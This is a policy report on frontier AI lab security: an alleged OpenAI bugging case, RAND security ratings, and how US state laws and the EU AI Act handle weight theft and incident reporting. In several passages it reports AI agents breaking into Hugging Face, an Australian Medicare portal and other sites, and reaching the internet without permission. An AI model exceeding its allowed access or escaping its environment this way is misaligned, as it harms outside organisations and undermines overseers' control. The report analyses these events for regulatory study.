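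Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly, controls their access and monitors them for signs of insider risk. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA, and the former senator Roy Blunt. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

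Some of these measures, including Anthropic's council, predate the alleged bugging. OpenAI hired Mahairas in August 2025, a month after Alfozan started work and more than a year before anyone found the recorder. The labs evidently took the threat of espionage seriously before the arrest, without a law requiring them to.

OpenAI's precautions were better at detecting a breach than at preventing one. If the complaint is right, an engineer with no work reason to be in the executive conference room got in and planted a device. But staff found it in about two days, and the company had footage and records that helped identify a suspect. Google took nineteen months to notice Ding's uploads. A recorder behind a television is probably easier to find than unusual traffic on a large network, so the comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should.

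Before its shares began trading in mid-November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned investors that foreign states and competitors might pressure employees after they joined. Background checks on applicants would do little about such pressure, since the employee may have been honest when hired.

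The listing should also have brought Anthropic under the commission's 2023 rule that listed companies must disclose serious cyber incidents. The rule is binding, but it exists to inform investors, so a company can comply by promptly describing a theft even if better security would have prevented it.

### The RAND ratings of December 2026

On December 4, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Hindustan Times also carried the news in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) adds that two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale.

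A lab at that level can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments, and said RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because an outsider can read a company's public documents and interview people who have worked there, but can't easily test whether its controls work. The rating could therefore be too high or too low. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report.

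The conclusion about state attackers is better supported, because Anthropic had already reached a similar conclusion. In an August risk report, it described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It judged its security inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and said no frontier developer met the necessary standard. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so it had little reason to exaggerate this weakness. It has built far more capable models, including Mythos, since Opus 4 came out in May 2025.

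The ratings are also close to what *AI 2027* predicted, which was that OpenBrain would be at SL3 some months before the theft. So the labs have the vulnerability that the scenario depends on, whether or not anyone exploits it.

By then the labs had more than weights to protect. On December 2, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Faisal notes that an adversary who obtained the same discoveries could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data. A rule that protected only weights would not cover these discoveries, even though a few pages of mathematics are much easier to carry out of a building than terabytes of weights, and executives or researchers might well discuss the discoveries in a conference room.

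Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs' spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about the risks. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require them to.

### Whether anyone has stolen closed weights

None of the incidents examined here is a publicly confirmed theft of a frontier developer's closed weights. Meta had already shared LLaMA outside the company when somebody leaked it, and the earlier cases at closed labs involved designs, a model's answers or unauthorised use. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of targeting conversations and files.

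In another intrusion, in September 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. This shows how easily a small team might get inside. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, explains that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws, so the intrusion was a test rather than a theft. An intruder who gets into one part of a company may still not be able to reach its model weights.

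The Hacktron case suggests that a RAND rating can go out of date quickly. If an AI model lets three people do what once took a larger, better-funded group, the same defences will stop fewer attackers, and a lab could fall below SL3 without changing its security.

The lack of a confirmed theft among these incidents is also poor evidence that the weights are safe. RAND found that most operations by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and a lab near SL3 may not have the monitoring to notice one. A lab that did notice would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the breach of its forum. An intelligence service that had stolen a model would also want to keep the theft secret, so that the lab would not investigate how it happened.

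This limits how far the incidents can test the two forecasts. Both Aschenbrenner's forecast and that of *AI 2027* concern a major Chinese theft, and the public has not yet seen officials respond to a confirmed case of such theft involving closed weights.

### Whether the bugging case has led to a rule

The case would easily pass the first test for any rule that officials made after the arrest. They learned of the alleged bugging within nine days of OpenAI finding the recorder, and the head of US intelligence commented on it by name. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI did not call the FBI.

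Clayton cited the case in support of the AI race and an existing task force, not to call for a new duty for the labs. The three leading bills in Congress in early December did not specifically require labs to protect their weights from theft, and press accounts traced the bills to other events. Eight weeks is a short time for legislation, although TSA issued its first pipeline directive about three weeks after the Colonial attack. TSA had emergency powers and a fuel shortage to justify using them, while Clayton had neither.

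A rule addressing the weakness at OpenAI would differ from most proposals for lab security. It would cover who can enter sensitive rooms, how often the company sweeps them for hidden devices, and how it handles staff with foreign offers or obligations. It might also require background checks or, like OpenBrain's contract in *AI 2027*, security clearances.

Such a rule could still come, but the bugging case would not necessarily be its cause. In December 2025, ten months before Alfozan's arrest, Congress told the Defense Department to cover insider threats in its security framework for AI contractors. If the department's future contracts require labs to screen their employees, officials may well cite the bugging case as a reason, but the requirement could stem from that earlier order. A specific clause that the department had not planned before October 2026, such as one on hidden recorders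 or access to meeting rooms, would be better evidence that the case led to the rule.

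## State and European laws that bind AI developers on security

OpenAI already had binding security duties when prosecutors announced the bugging case in October 2026, but none came from the US federal government. California's SB 53 had applied since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act had imposed duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. These are the broadest security mandates on frontier developers so far, so the prediction's accuracy depends heavily on whether a theft led to any of them.

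### What the four laws require

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely the same | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
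| Protecting weights | Publish a security plan for unreleased weights and follow it | Largely the same | The same, with a yearly outside audit | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Reporting | "Critical safety incidents" within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | "Serious incidents" without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
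| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the plan and audits due from 2028 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

The three state laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the laws' computing threshold matches the one in Biden's Executive Order 14110, so that threshold remains in state law although the order was revoked.

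European fines can be much larger than California's. A company with $20 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to $600 million under European law, while the California attorney general would have to prove 600 violations to reach that sum.

### A duty to follow one's own plan

SB 53 requires large developers to have a security plan but lets them choose the level of security. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires each developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it keeps insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights. The developer must then implement and comply with the framework. The attorney general can sue if the developer violates its framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it.

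Lawyers describe this kind of clause differently. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* says the Illinois act, whose clause has the same wording as California's, requires developers to adopt safeguards against theft and tampering. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes California's version as a duty to document cybersecurity practices. The wording better supports the Forum's reading, since neither law names a safeguard or a kind of attacker. But Nee is right that the duty goes beyond paperwork, because a company must address security and maintain whatever safeguards it describes.

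SB 53 requires a lab to describe its security plan accurately, even if the plan is limited. A lab that honestly planned for RAND's SL2 and reached it would probably comply. So would a lab that openly declined to defend against states, much as Anthropic did in its August 2026 risk report.

Outsiders may not learn much from the plans, because companies can redact details to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity. Illinois addresses this by requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the act the first in the United States to do so. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version that predates the signed act, lets auditors see the unredacted plan and bars them from having a financial interest in the company. It also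 allows the developer to make auditors read sensitive material on its premises and to restrict their notes. From 2028, auditors will check whether a developer follows its security plan, but not whether the plan would stop a foreign intelligence service.

California also bars developers from retaliating against employees who report that the company has broken the law, which includes breaking its own security plan. The protection applies to staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred. They can report it to the attorney general, federal authorities or a superior. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo to OpenAI's board was roughly this kind of complaint, but he worked on controlling future AI systems, and it is unclear whether the law would have covered him.

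### A European duty to secure the model

Article 55 of the AI Act goes further by requiring the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A company can violate this duty even if it follows its own plan. Anthropic's risk report also called the company's security inadequate for its more capable models. That admission is good disclosure in California, but a European regulator could cite it as evidence of a violation.

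The act does not define "adequate". One of its recitals (explanatory passages that guide interpretation) mentions model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised access, and suggests securing algorithms and servers as well as weights. This scope is wider than that of the American clauses and might cover the design details taken from OpenAI's forum in 2023, but a recital creates no duty by itself.

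The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The security chapter requires each signatory to set a goal stating which attackers its defences should stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version dropped the reference to RAND and left more of the choice to the company.

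So even the strictest of the four laws does not clearly require protection against the attacker in *AI 2027*. The Commission could decide that "adequate" means more for a model that can hack than for one that writes emails, but it has not yet interpreted the word in a published decision.

### Most thefts would not have to be reported

Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The Illinois text has the same condition, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes New York's definition as essentially the same. A spy who copied the weights and ran the model quietly in a foreign data centre would cause no visible injury, so none of the three states would require a lab to report a theft like the one in *AI 2027* when it happened.

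The other three kinds of critical incident are just as narrow. The first is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The second is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

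Two of the states require a lab to report an incident quickly. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the 72-hour period in Illinois starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. All three laws are stricter about imminent danger to life, which a developer in California or Illinois must disclose within 24 hours. These deadlines don't apply to a theft that falls outside the definition of a reportable incident.

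The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" doesn't make clear whether it covers model theft. It lists four kinds of incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A stolen model might count as harm to property, but copying a model leaves the original intact. The code of practice explicitly treats the copying of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives signatories five days to send a first report.

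The code also covers events below that threshold. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the code directs signatories to consider "near misses" when identifying risks, and to reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest the risks are no longer acceptable. The act never mentions near misses. When an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in May 2026, the code arguably gave the company a reason to review its safeguards, but no duty to report the event to Brussels.

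### California's stronger bill, and the governor's veto

California's legislature had already passed a bill that would have required developers to secure model weights. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Before training a covered model, developers would have had to put in place reasonable cybersecurity protections appropriate to the risk, including from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". (An advanced persistent threat is a patient, well-resourced attacker, often working for a state.) Developers would also have had to report a theft of weights within 72 hours, even if it had harmed no one.

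Wiener's first draft had a clause on stolen weights a month before the Ding indictment became public and five months before The New York Times described OpenAI's forum breach, so neither case can explain the clause. The 2023 LLaMA leak may have influenced it, since the draft also covered the "inadvertent release" of weights.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, twelve weeks after the Times story. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, though smaller models might be just as dangerous, and he asked a group of experts to study the subject. The public already knew of two thefts of secrets from leading American labs, but the only bill that would have required protection against sophisticated attackers still failed. Newsom's reasons had little to do with security, so the veto doesn't show that he thought theft unimportant.

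The final version of the experts' report came out in June 2025. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report strongly emphasised transparency and reporting, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 the following month to require published safety plans. As amended in the Assembly on September 5, the bill required developers to publish safety frameworks, release transparency reports and report critical incidents, according to a California Legislature analysis. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

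SB 53 opens with sixteen findings, none of which mentions a breach, a leak or a stolen model. They cite the experts' report, testimony at legislative hearings and the risks of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They also note that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough. Given that finding, California appears to have based the weights clause on a promise the industry had already made and added a penalty. The clause covers only "unreleased" weights, as did the voluntary commitments of July 2023.

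### New York and Illinois copy the template

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025. That version used SB 1047's language on stolen weights and would have required developers to report a theft that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even before any harm occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amendments cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

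In both states, the duties concerning theft became weaker after the forum breach and the Ding case became public. Industry lobbying and the governors' wish for a common standard are more likely reasons than any judgment about the thefts. Still, if thefts pushed lawmakers towards stricter rules, these duties should have become stronger.

Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modelled on the laws in California and New York. The Daily Herald quoted a warning, made at the signing, that a handful of companies could otherwise escape accountability and pass the costs on to ordinary people. The quoted passage does not mention theft.

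The act could not have been a response to the Hugging Face breach. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the bill as enrolled on May 29, meaning that both chambers had passed it. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach fifteen days later.

### How the cybersecurity duty got into the AI Act

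The European duty is older still. The Commission's original April 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and its June 2023 position required developers of foundation models to achieve appropriate levels of safety and cybersecurity. In December 2023, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a special tier of duties, including cybersecurity, for models with systemic risk. Both sides had approved the final text by the end of May 2024.

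The Ding indictment became public three months after the December agreement, and the New York Times published its story on OpenAI's forum six weeks after the final approval. The LLaMA leak is therefore the only known incident from 2023 that European lawmakers could have learned from. The recital's mention of accidental leaks and unauthorised releases fits that leak, and some negotiators probably had it in mind. But the Parliament was responding to ChatGPT and the rapid spread of such models, and a cybersecurity duty was a natural part of a law that already imposed one on high-risk AI systems.

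The date when the Commission could start enforcing these rules was also set long before the breaches. In *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, published in July 2025, Bertuzzi wrote that the duties would apply for a year before the Commission gained full investigative powers in August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, repeated the plan in 2026 while discussing Anthropic's Mythos. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, she said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would then become mandatory. OpenAI's agents happened to break into Hugging Face three weeks before the powers began.

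### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Lawyers disagree about whether the law required this.

The argument against a duty starts from the definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that the breach did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines, but those guidelines are not binding.

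Another objection is that the act may not cover unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the duties on incident reports and cybersecurity apply only once a company has placed a model on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If the objection is right, a lab would have no obligations to the Commission for a model it kept in-house, including any duty to protect the weights adequately, even if that model was its most dangerous and the one thieves had most reason to steal.

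Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues instead that the breach was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. Some of the agents ran on GPT‑5.6 Sol, which helps this argument. If OpenAI had already put that model on the European market, it could hardly treat the model as a prototype. The act also requires providers to manage risks over a model's whole life, which would be odd if nothing before the release counted.

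The objection about harm seems the more serious of the two for this incident, because it follows from the definition and doesn't depend on which model did what. But the Commission will decide first, and its guidelines show which reading it prefers. A court would make the final decision.

OpenAI has been less forthcoming about other cases. In May 2026 its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and independent researchers made this public in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had not filed an incident report about it with the AI Office. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit flaws. According to Euractiv, OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a discussion forum, but Hennis wrote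 that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving a report on that case.

Governments outside Europe have had to rely on companies to report breaches voluntarily. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for how it handled the notification.

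### The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily after the summer's breaches. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

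Reports differ on when the requests went out. Huxiu wrote that Virkkunen had confirmed a round of requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers by August 29. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, dates the requests about the breaches to October. Both can be true if the Commission first wrote to all these providers and then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more.

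Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. Some of the legal experts who commented in October doubted that the act applies that broadly.

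Like the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas, a request for information has limited force by itself, but a formal investigation could end in a fine or an order to change how a company tests its models. The published accounts don't suggest that the Commission is asking whether China could steal the weights, though its security questions may be broad enough to include that.

### American attorneys general

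State officials have used older laws against OpenAI. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records on the Hugging Face breach and suggested that it might have violated consumer protection and privacy statutes, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 20. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued another on September 30 as part of an investigation into multiple "incidents" and said he was monitoring the industry's broader compliance with California laws.

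Those laws include SB 53, which only Bonta can enforce. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the state's definition of a critical safety incident, so a case for failing to report would be hard to win. A case about OpenAI's framework might be easier to win. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk from models that get around oversight. If OpenAI published such a procedure and its staff did not follow it in May or July, the company could owe a penalty even if the breach was not reportable. Bonta has not publicly accused OpenAI of this.

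The same route would be open after a theft of model weights. A lab that had promised in its framework to watch for large data transfers, and then failed to, could face a penalty for breaking that promise. The fine would be trivial compared with the loss, but the lawsuit would reveal facts that companies have usually kept private.

### The four tests

Legislators could have known about at least one theft before they passed most of these laws. Those in California and New York could have read about the forum breach and the Ding case before they passed their 2025 laws. Illinois legislators could also have read the distillation complaints of early 2026 and reports about the outsiders who gained access to Mythos. The legislators who passed the AI Act could have known only about the LLaMA leak.

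The link between breaches and these laws is much weaker when judged by the reasons given for them. SB 53's findings cite no incident, and the Illinois act's sponsors and supporters cited other states' laws and accountability in their statements. A remark in a hearing may connect a breach to one of the votes, but it would have to outweigh SB 53's long list of reasons, which doesn't mention thefts.

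The clauses only partly match the incidents. A plan to keep insiders and outsiders from copying unreleased weights addresses the danger in both forecasts. It would not have covered what thieves took from closed labs, which was forum posts at OpenAI and chip designs at Google. If lawmakers had drafted the clause in response to either case, they would probably have mentioned designs or confidential research. The AI Act's recital does mention algorithms, but lawmakers finished it before the public knew that OpenAI had lost any.

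No theft from a lab appears to have triggered any of the four laws. The last test provides the strongest evidence for this, because nearly every security clause can be traced to an earlier text. The White House commitments of July 2023 had the phrase about unreleased weights, Biden's order had the computing threshold, and Wiener's bill of February 2024 had a stronger duty than any state later adopted. New York and Illinois then followed California.

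The summer's breaches do seem to have triggered the Commission's inquiry, although not the law or the powers behind it. Officials knew about the breaches, partly from OpenAI's report, and according to press accounts, the inquiry is about them. Its questions about environments that models cannot break out of match what went wrong. The Commission would probably have sent the industry some requests after August 2 in any case, but before OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked other organisations, it had no evident plan to single out the two companies.

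The Commission could also use those powers after a theft. If a foreign state copied the weights of a model on sale in Europe, the Commission could investigate the lab within days under the existing cybersecurity duty, provided someone reported the theft. The US federal government has no comparable law, so it would have to find an emergency power, as TSA did in 2021, or pass a new law.
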